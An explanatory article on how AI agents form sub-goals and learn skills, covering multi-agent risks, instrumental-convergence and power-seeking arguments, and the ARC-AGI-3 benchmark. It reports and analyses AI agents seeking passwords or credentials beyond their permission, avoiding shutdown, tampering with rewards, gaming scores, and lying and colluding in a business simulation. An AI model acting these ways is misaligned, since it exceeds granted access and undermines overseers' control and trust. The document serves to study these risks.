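# AI agents that set sub-goals and learn new skills: planning, risk and interaction between agents

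## Goals, sub-goals, plans and skills in an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its situation, choosing an action and carrying it out with tools such as a web browser, a file system or an e-mail account. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it receives. While a simple chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent opens files, runs programs, reads the results and acts again, sometimes for hours, until it finishes the work or gets stuck.

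A person usually supplies the goal, but seldom every step towards it. The agent has to work out sub-goals, which are intermediate goals it adopts because reaching them helps it reach another goal. A plan is an ordered set of sub-goals or actions meant to lead from the present situation to the goal, and a skill is a way of doing something that the agent can reuse. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio links autonomy to the forming of sub-goals, since a system that must figure out how to achieve a goal set by humans forms goals of its own in doing so. People can think over the goal beforehand, but the agent forms its sub-goals during the work, often with nobody watching.

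### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the main cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way, so an office task can illustrate the steps equally well. Suppose a manager asks an agent to e-mail last month's travel costs to the sales team before noon.

1. The software around the model joins the manager's request to some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text, called the prompt, to the model. The goal (costs to the sales team by noon) comes from the manager.
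2. The model writes out some reasoning: the figures are probably in the finance folder, so the file has to be found first. Finding the file is a sub-goal, and it comes from the agent. The manager never mentioned a file.
3. The model's output ends in a tool call, here a request to search the folder. The surrounding software runs the search.
4. The software adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model. The file exists, but only the finance team can open it.
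5. The model reasons again, now with this new fact in front of it, and getting permission to open the file becomes a sub-goal. The agent might write to the finance team. It might also look for a password in somebody's notes.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user instead of a tool call. Bolin calls everything between the request and that message one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. Researchers call a sub-goal like the one in step 5 instrumental, because access helps with many different goals.

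An agent's closing message is a poor guide to whether it reached the goal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that ends its work with "Your flight has been booked". The agent has succeeded only if the airline's database now holds a reservation.

In this set-up, a plan is a piece of text that the model wrote earlier and reads again later. Codex has a tool used only to update it. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. The plan takes up part of this window, and a long task can fill the rest. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter substitute that may leave out a restriction the manager mentioned in passing two hours earlier.

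The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it step by step. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) separates it from the environment, the world in which the task takes place. In the office example, the code that runs the search belongs to the harness and the finance folder to the environment. Usage has not settled, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports that practitioners often blur the terms "harness" and "scaffold". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* treats an agent's behaviour as the product of four layers (model, harness, tools and environment). Separating these layers matters when diagnosing misbehaviour, because a well-trained model can still do damage through a carelessly built harness or a tool with too many permissions.

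The reasoning in steps 2 and 5 is the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. This reasoning helps the model choose what to do. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the open model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through mazes, and used small classifiers to decode its internal activity before and after it reasoned. Before reasoning, the activity held a rough map of the maze and several planned moves. Afterwards it had narrowed towards the next move. The chain of thought is often the best evidence incident investigators have of why an agent acted as it did, though it can leave out things that influenced the action, and outsiders may not be able to read all of it. In Bolin's example, Codex receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's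 servers can decrypt.

### Where sub-goals come from

Some sub-goals come straight from a person's instructions, as when the manager writes "ask finance for the file first". Instructions also carry unstated limits. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) uses the example of "buy me new shoes". The buyer has a shoe size, a budget and probably a date in mind, and an agent that takes the request literally can deliver shoes that don't fit, cost too much or arrive too late.

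Other sub-goals come from the agent's reasoning during the task. Arghal and colleagues tested an agent on a grid where a locked door blocked the way to a goal square and the key, which had no value in itself, lay elsewhere. In all 100 runs, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the best route were towards it. The agent could therefore adopt a useful sub-goal, but sometimes still pursued it when it no longer helped. The prompt's explanation of what keys and doors were for may account for this, as may a tendency left over from training.

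Training is the third source, and the hardest to see. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not the designers intended that behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a trading agent, trained in this way to maximise profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. Manipulating the benchmark became a sub-goal because it increased the agent's profit.

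Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Bengio describes it as following the letter of the law while breaking its spirit, and gives the example of companies. Society lets them pursue profit within the law because profit roughly tracks useful goods and services, but some find it cheaper to pollute and pay the fine. Similarly, an agent scored on whether a cost report arrives by noon could get full marks by sending an empty report.

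Habits formed in this way can carry over to tasks where they are unwanted. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes its agents deferred to other agents in large part because they had been trained to work under another agent's direction. There is better evidence from Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition in which Claude models lied to rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic blamed this behaviour on training on business tasks and training meant to make the model resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either.

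An observer who sees only an agent's action often cannot tell where the sub-goal behind it came from. An agent that asks for access to a folder may be following an order, solving a problem or doing what scored well in training. An order would be in the prompt, and reasoning usually leaves some trace in the chain of thought. A habit learned in training may leave no trace in either, and exposing it then requires comparing models with different training, as Anthropic did.

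### Where an agent keeps its skills

A skill can be stored in the model's trained weights, in notes within its working text, or in code and instructions outside the model. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* uses PDF forms to illustrate the difference between the first and the last. Claude's weights already held a good deal of knowledge about PDF documents from training, but Claude was poor at manipulating them directly, such as filling in a form. Anthropic supplied the missing ability as a folder of files outside the model.

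The agent reads the folder in stages. When the agent starts up, the harness puts only the skill's name and a short description into the prompt. If the skill seems relevant to a task, the agent reads the main instruction file. It opens a separate file on forms only when it has a form to fill in. The folder also contains a short program that lists all the fields in a PDF. The agent can run this program without reading its code, which saves space in the context window, and the program gives the same result each time.

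Notes in the working text don't last as long. If an agent is halfway through the travel costs when it discovers that one office reports in euros, it can write this down and use it for the rest of the job. The note is lost when the conversation ends unless someone or something saves it. Anthropic advises users to have Claude turn what worked and what went wrong into a stored skill. It hopes eventually to let agents create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

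People can read, correct or delete a stored skill, but they can't read a skill in the model's weights in the same way, and removing one usually requires more training. However, stored skills are easy to share, and Anthropic warns that a malicious one could direct the agent to send private data elsewhere.

### What it means to call an agent goal-directed

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They keep it apart from ability. A weak agent that does its best is fully goal-directed even if it fails, and a strong agent that coasts is not. Their measure compares three levels of performance:

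goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best possible with the agent's abilities − random)

A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In one test, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked with an inaccurate ruler. Suppose random choice gives towers averaging 15 cm, the model's measuring ability would allow 17 cm, and the model reaches 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choice, so its score is 0.75. To estimate the height that a model's measuring ability would allow, the researchers tested measuring as a separate task and simulated how well a model with that accuracy would build. Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. They typically took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger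 task.

Saying that an agent has a goal implies something about what it would do in other circumstances. Unlike an agent acting only from habit, it will tend to look for another route to the goal if one closes, and its behaviour will change if the goal changes.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse runs through a maze towards some cheese, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and the run fits all three. If the cheese is removed, a mouse wandering at random scores the same on one earlier definition as a mouse searching hard. They grant that measuring ability separately, as Everitt and colleagues do, could deal with the second kind of puzzle. Deciding how precisely to describe the goal is harder. The shoe buyer's agent has the same problem, because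 its goal is written in plain English but still has unclear boundaries. The objection seems right as a reason not to state an agent's goal more precisely than the evidence allows. It is a much weaker reason not to use a rough description to predict what the agent will do when something gets in its way.

None of this requires an agent to have desires. Observers can interpret an animal's behaviour by starting from drives they are fairly sure of, such as feeding and fleeing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models both the drives and the beliefs are in doubt, so a given action fits many explanations. Philosophers also disagree about what a desire is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents have desires according to several leading theories, which define desire by how a system is disposed to act or by what best explains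 its behaviour. On a theory that ties desire to felt pleasure, a system without consciousness has no desires. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-desires", which lets people discuss the behaviour without settling whether the system really has desires.

### Several agents at once

Many systems now use more than one agent. In the most common arrangement, an orchestrator hands out parts of a task to sub-agents, which carry them out. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) mentions Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which delegates in this way through a tool. The orchestrator uses a sub-agent much as it uses any other tool, by sending a request and getting back a result. It arrives at a sub-goal by reasoning and passes it to the sub-agent as an instruction. That instruction becomes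 the sub-agent's whole goal, and the sub-agent may never see the purpose behind it.

Agents can also interact as equals, each with its own goal and no one in charge. Two companies' purchasing agents might bargain, or several agents might work on the same files for different people. Anthropic finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but have trouble when they must deal with long-lived peers.

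Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. For example, driving on the left or on the right is safe if everyone follows the same rule, but a mixture is deadly. The researchers tested this with two language models, one trained on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and the other on Indian rules (pull over to the left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

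Conflict arises when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and miss an available result that would have been better for someone without hurting anyone else. For example, an assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This is slightly convenient for the user, but if everybody's assistant does it, nobody can get a table.

Collusion is cooperation that other people do not want. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and in markets with two competitors the stations' margins rose by 28%. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up together. The evidence is indirect because it rests on margins rather than a recorded agreement, but algorithms can learn to collude without anyone intending it. Whether matching one another's behaviour is harmful depends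 on the setting, since it keeps the road safe when drivers do it but can cheat customers when sellers do.

Hammond and colleagues think better models should help with miscoordination, because it is largely a failure to communicate and predict well. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they stem from what the agents are pursuing. The report also lists seven risk factors behind these failures: information asymmetries (some agents know things others do not), network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquires abilities or goals that no member has), and multi-agent security.

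Anderson describes a dilemma for companies that train agents to work in groups. An agent that holds stubbornly to its own task is harder to draw into collusion than one that readily goes along with its peers, but it is more likely to fight the others over that task.

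## The argument that agents with sub-goals are a new kind of risk

An agent that sets its own sub-goals may choose one its user would have forbidden. The office agent that could not open the finance folder might ask for permission, but it might also look for a password in somebody's notes. Many researchers believe this freedom makes agents dangerous in a way that earlier software was not, and that the danger will grow as agents become more capable.

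1. A capable agent that receives a goal chooses its own means of reaching it.
2. Some means help with almost any goal. They include money, computing power, access, information, influence over people and simply staying in operation.
3. An agent that chooses means because they work will therefore often have a reason to seek these things, even if nobody asked it to.
4. Unless its other aims, its training or outside controls outweigh that reason, the agent will sometimes act on it.
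5. People want many of the same resources, and they want to be able to stop the agent. A capable enough agent could therefore end up working against them, perhaps with catastrophic results.

Few people dispute that agents choose their own means, or that some means are useful for many goals. People disagree about how often an agent would act in a certain way because it is useful for many goals, and how far the agent would go.

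### Where the argument comes from

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, explains sub-goals using the example of a journey. Anyone who wants to get to Europe from North America has to get to an airport first, so reaching the airport becomes a sub-goal. Hinton worries that an agent able to form sub-goals will soon discover that gaining more control over its surroundings helps with almost any goal, not just travel.

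The idea is older than today's agents. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, traces it to Stephen Omohundro, writing in 2008, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Both expected a sufficiently intelligent system to want to survive, keep its existing desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wanted. In 2012 Bostrom argued that certain achievements would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents were likely to pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, high intelligence alone doesn't ensure that a system will want good things.

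Staying in operation is the clearest example of such a sub-goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to stay in operation even if it does not fear death. An agent has a similar reason to keep its goal. If an agent wants as many paperclips as possible and somebody rewrites it to want as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips, which is a worse outcome by the agent's present goal. Tarsney groups survival, resources, information and open options as forms of power.

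Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned these ideas into six premises about the years up to 2070:

- It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would do for them.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but look attractive enough to use anyway.
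- Some systems in use will seek power with serious results, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage.
- Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying such probabilities quickly produces a small number, so six premises at 60% each would have a joint probability of just under 5%. His own figures varied from premise to premise, but their product was also about 5%. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%, and he described the original as highly unstable.

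Bengio, who counts an agent as autonomous once it forms its own sub-goals, has a similar worry. He argues that controlling its environment arises naturally as a sub-goal for such an agent, because control improves the chances of reaching many goals. In his most extreme example, people ask an AI system to fix climate change without making clear what counts as harm, and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity because humans are the main obstacle to a fix.

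Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe another source of risk, which hardly depends on the agent's original goal. An agent trained to earn reward might gain control of the mechanism that gives the reward and set its own reward to the maximum. It would then have a reason to stay in operation and to stop people from undoing the change. Since the possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is, they call for precaution before anyone builds such agents.

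Governments have taken up the concern too. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) mentions the international summit that the British government held in 2023 and SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. Thorstad thinks so much attention needs a strong argument to justify it, and doubts that one exists.

### How an agent's sub-goal differs from a fault in a tool

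Machines caused accidents long before AI. A plane crashes because a part fails or somebody gives a wrong command. An agent can look for a password without any fault or wrong command, because doing so can be an effective step towards a goal that everybody approved.

A fault also tends to make a machine worse at its job, which is often how people notice it. Stealing the password, however, would improve the office agent's performance, at least if the manager judges it by whether the travel costs arrive before noon. A training procedure that scores only the result would reward the theft and make the agent more likely to steal again.

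The harm may also be hard to repair. Carlsmith compares power-seeking agents with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to spread. An agent that is blocked one way may try another. Ordinary safety measures are designed for faults that stay where they are, so they may fail against a system that looks for gaps in them.

Learning new skills gives an agent more ways to pursue its goals. An agent that can't write programs can't break into a server, even if doing so would help it reach a goal. Bengio and colleagues name persuasion, deception and programming as abilities that a system could learn from human behaviour or acquire through reinforcement learning. They also point out that an AI system can run many copies of itself at once. A developer's tests of an agent don't cover the skills it stores afterwards.

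People already combine harmful sub-goals with the skill to pursue them. An employee may commit fraud to meet a sales target, and may do it skilfully for years. The combination is new in software that companies install like a tool, sometimes with less supervision than they would give a new employee. The comparison with employees also weakens the argument, because most employees who could commit fraud do not.

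### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to replace intuitions about power with proofs. They worked with Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite number of states. An agent moves between states by choosing actions, whose results sometimes depend partly on chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward over time as any policy can.

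A small example contains the main idea. Suppose an agent can either stop or continue. If it stops, it ends in outcome A for good. If it continues, it can choose later between outcomes B, C and D. Nobody knows how much the agent values each outcome, so treat the four values as independent draws from one continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible. Each outcome then has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Stopping is the better action only if A is the best outcome, so:

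P(continuing is best) = P(B is best) + P(C is best) + P(D is best) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4

If continuing kept n outcomes open instead of three, the probability would be n/(n + 1), or 99% for 99 outcomes. If A stands for shutdown, an agent with a randomly chosen goal would do better to avoid it three times out of four with three outcomes, although neither survival nor power has any special value in the example.

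The general proof does not need independent draws. Any four different values, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. A receives the 4 in six of these, and continuing is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues count reshufflings of rewards in the same way. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of every future available after another. Whenever the smaller set is better under a reward function, swapping the rewards of corresponding states produces a reward function under which the larger set is better. Under some conditions on how the states connect, the larger set is therefore better in at least as many reshufflings as the smaller one.

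They also give power a formula, where s is a state and γ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much the agent values later reward:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and the formula averages over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s), the reward for already being in s, leaves only the part that the agent can influence. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, while a state that lets the agent pick either of two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random numbers is higher on average than a single one.

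The result also applies to larger worlds, such as the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

However, more power is not always better. Suppose one road leads to a junction with three possible destinations, while another leads directly to two of the same three. The junction offers more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the direct road is best in two cases out of three because it reaches either of those two destinations sooner.

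Turner and colleagues' proofs concern optimal policies in finite worlds, and they write that these do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also conjecture that optimal agents will hoard resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad challenges this way of counting by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to go in and stay there. Developers could then make an agent harmless by offering it a big enough Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see little difference between these states, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, which also undermines the inference about shutdown.

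The best reply is to drop the counting and argue that an agent with a job to do has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, because it can't finish the job in either. But that reason comes from the job, so it is only as strong as the agent's attachment to finishing it.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow thinks Bostrom's definition conflates two claims. Power may be useful to an agent that already has it but not worth pursuing for an agent that doesn't. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might fail anyway. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to collect resources or improve itself.

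Defining power as the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up does not help either. Power is then useful by definition, but that doesn't show that AI systems would seek it, since free birthday candles are useful in the same sense and nobody expects AI systems to accumulate them.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are selected at random. In a single choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But in more complicated choices, Gallow finds that she is biased towards acts with more predictable results, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that lead to more choices later.

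The bias towards keeping desires follows from the same arithmetic as the stop-or-continue example. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and choose between a and b, or first adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Keeping her desires leaves two possible results, and changing them leaves one. If the values of the three results are independent draws from one distribution, keeping her desires is best with probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require even this part of Bostrom's list, because an agent can be perfectly good at choosing means without preserving its goals.

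Gallow warns against treating a preference for having later choices as a preference for survival. In his example, Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so her desires will often favour it. He also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to say either.

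One reply is that many useful things have much smaller drawbacks for software than for a person. Becoming a billionaire takes years, whereas an agent can search a folder for passwords in seconds. Gallow anticipates a version of this reply and answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about its desires. That is a good answer for a mind we know nothing about, but it is weaker for the office agent, whose instructions include a deadline and perhaps nothing about staying out of other people's notes.

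*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a different reply about shutdown, which is that some goals require an agent to keep running for a certain time. Shutting the agent down earlier reduces its success as a matter of logic, so the reply does not depend on a statistical bias across random goals. It answers Gallow only for such goals, and the agent still has to weigh the loss against whatever else it values, such as following a person's order to stop.

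Tarsney tries to defend part of the original claim. He finds that power is a convergent goal in several precise senses, but that we often cannot rank options by how much power they give without knowing something about the agent's final goals. For example, extra computing power may matter more to an agent doing mathematics, and a large budget to one organising a conference. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, the general argument is least informative about agents with limited opportunities, including those that companies use for office work.

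Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people like money, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Very few want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without wanting to wipe out its rivals, since it may care at least somewhat about the welfare of their people.

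These comparisons depend on the agent having something that restrains it, as most people do. Thorstad thinks language models may well have it. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fair evidence that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when somebody describes one, but much weaker evidence about what an agent will do hours into a difficult task, when the forbidden step is small and nobody has pointed it out. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face sought access and credentials, which is more than such conversations would lead one to expect.

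### How large the goal has to be

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has separately objected that resources and influence help most with large goals, so the argument applies only to agents whose final goals are large enough to benefit and who will pursue those goals to extreme results. The office agent gains something from access to the finance folder, but it would gain nothing from taking over the company, and it has no use for power once it has sent the e-mail.

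Ngo also doubts that human history shows what intelligent agents naturally do. People conquered the world without a centuries-long plan. They invented slightly better tools and explored slightly further, and evolution had made them want power for its own sake. Agents without that desire might care less than people do about large projects. They might have small goals, or follow rules instead of aiming at results.

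But goals can grow beyond the setting that produced them. Ngo notes that some people devote their lives to influencing the whole world or the distant future, although evolution never selected anyone for that. Companies also have a motive to produce agents with wider aims. An agent that helps to run a business has to compare actions by their effects over years, and an instruction such as "increase profit" has no end point.

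Ngo's objection therefore matters most for the claim about humanity losing control. An agent with a modest goal needs only a modest amount of power, but that may still include access to someone else's password.

### Trained models are neither optimal nor random

Real agents do not follow optimal policies. In an online debate with Turner, Ngo argued that the best possible policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need unlimited computing power. Facts about that policy might reveal little about a trained model, which has learned a collection of useful but imperfect habits. Turner defended the theorem as a simplified first step.

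Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that ignoring the point had been a serious error. He now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about AI safety. He also thinks the original paper confused the reward used in training with what a trained agent wants. Reward changes a model's weights, but that doesn't mean the model will value reward itself, just as a dog that learns to sit for biscuits need not think about biscuits whenever it sits.

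In a 2022 sequel with Prasad Tadepalli, Turner dropped the requirement that agents be optimal and replaced it with retargetability, which means that changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent's choices from one outcome to another. The stop-or-continue example still works. Suppose the agent accepts any outcome that is good enough, and only one of the four qualifies. If every outcome is equally likely to be that one, the agent has to continue in three cases out of four. The sequel covers agents that settle for good enough results and agents that sample a few plans at random and choose the best. It addresses the complaint about optimality fairly well, but offers little insight into which goals training will produce.

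An agent's goals are not picked at random, either. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the road, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of ways to rearrange the values so that he prefers a crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one. He thinks a capable model trained on reasonably good examples may likewise end up with reasonable values, and not just by luck.

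Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspect that avoiding bad incentives will be hard. There are plenty of examples in small systems. In one, researchers rewarded a simulated robot for the height of a red toy brick, hoping that it would stack the brick on a blue one, but the robot stood the red brick on end instead. Thorstad replies that such cases involve very simple systems, and that broad training narrows the range of mistakes. Broad training may well reduce misunderstandings, but it offers less protection against an agent that understands what the designers wanted and has learned that something else earns a higher score.

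Because an agent's goals are not random, avoiding shutdown can be more or less common than the 3/4 in the example. Training that rewards finished tasks could raise the figure, since it gives an agent reasons to keep running and to acquire whatever the tasks require. If training instead rewards stopping on request, shutdown becomes more valuable to the agent and the figure could fall close to zero. The theorem shows why caution is reasonable when nothing is known about an agent's goals, but once something is known, tests of the agent are better evidence.

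### AI without agency

One response is to avoid building agents. Bengio argues that the safest kind of AI would have no agency, and he and his colleagues have proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world without trying to change it. Its world model would produce theories that might explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer.

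A system that only predicts might still influence events, since a forecast about an election can change how people vote. The researchers therefore want the system to answer as if it did not exist, or as if its answers had no effect on the world. They also want to fix its training objective independently of what happens in the world, so that it cannot improve its score by making its predictions come true.

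Scientist AI has three proposed uses. It could help researchers form hypotheses and design experiments, help them build more intelligent systems safely, and act as a guardrail for agents. For example, before the office agent opened somebody's notes, the guardrail would estimate the probability that this would cause harm. It would block the step if the estimate exceeded a limit people had set.

The obvious objection is that agents are more useful. If a system only explains how to send out the travel costs, the manager still has to get them sent. Tarsney expects systems that carry out complex plans to have potentially enormous economic value because they can replace human labour. One of Carlsmith's six premises is that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. A company that gave up agents would lose business to competitors that kept them.

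The guardrail is the best answer to this, because it lets people keep using their agents. Bengio and colleagues also suggest restricting an agent's knowledge to one field, limiting the actions it can take, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. These measures leave the agent fewer harmful means to choose from, but each also makes it less useful. A guardrail has difficulty with long tasks, where a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to harm.

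Whether a system stays free of agency also depends on the people who use it. Bengio described the language models of 2023 as having little or no agency, but pointed out that the program Auto-GPT had already turned them into systems that pursued goals. The same could happen to a Scientist AI. If it can identify which action is most likely to achieve a goal, somebody can write a short program that repeatedly queries it for the next action and carries that action out.

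## ARC-AGI-3: games in which the agent must find the goal itself

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, or standard test, made up of 135 small video games that come without instructions, rules or stated goals. Unlike the office agent, whose manager gave it a goal, an agent playing these games has to work out what counts as winning before it can plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet founded, released the games in March 2026.

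Chollet's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. These puzzles provide all the information at the start, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to act to get information. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four abilities that the games test: exploration (finding things out by acting), modelling (turning observations into rules that predict what will happen), goal-setting (deciding which future state to aim for) and planning (including changing course when a plan fails).

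The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", because they wanted to test reasoning rather than knowledge of the world. A player can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects chase others. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

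### One game, from first move to solved level

The games have four-character codes instead of names, since a name might give away the goal. In the public game cd82, the player controls a container that can turn and take on paint. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains enough of the game's rules to show how a player might complete a level.

1. The player presses the keys one at a time. The sub-goal is to learn the controls. One key turns the container and another dips it in paint.
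2. The player turns the container, dips it again and compares the results. Which side takes the paint depends on which way the container is facing. Finding this rule is a second sub-goal, and it needs an experiment, because a single dip doesn't reveal it.
3. The player looks for something to aim at. There is a pattern in the top-left corner, though nothing marks it as a target. The player guesses that the level will end once the paint reproduces it.
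4. The player works backwards from the pattern. Before each dip the container has to face the right way, so each position becomes a sub-goal, and together they make a plan.
5. The player carries out the plan and compares the result with the pattern. If the guess was right, the level ends and the next one begins. If nothing happens, either the plan or the guess was wrong.

Step 3 sets the benchmark apart. In the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the agent that fetched a key to open a door had a prompt explaining what keys and doors were for. In cd82, the player has to guess the purpose of everything on the screen and gets no partial credit to confirm the guess.

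### Scoring by the number of moves

An agent could also win by trying everything. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) had tried out the format with three games, and the best entry in the competition that went with it mainly predicted which actions would change the picture and tried those. The full benchmark penalises this kind of search by comparing the agent's moves with a person's:

level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

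Here a is the number of actions the agent took to complete the level, and h is the human baseline, which ARC Prize sets to the median number of actions among people who completed the level. The limit of 1.15 stops a single lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

If the human baseline for a level is 18 actions and an agent needs 24, then h/a = 18/24 = 0.75, and the level score is 0.75² = 0.5625, or about 56%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. ARC Prize stops the agent at about five times the baseline. A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero.

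Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40% for the game. The final score is the average over all the games.

Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so an agent can think for any length of time between moves. The score therefore measures how much experience the agent needs, but not how much it reasons.

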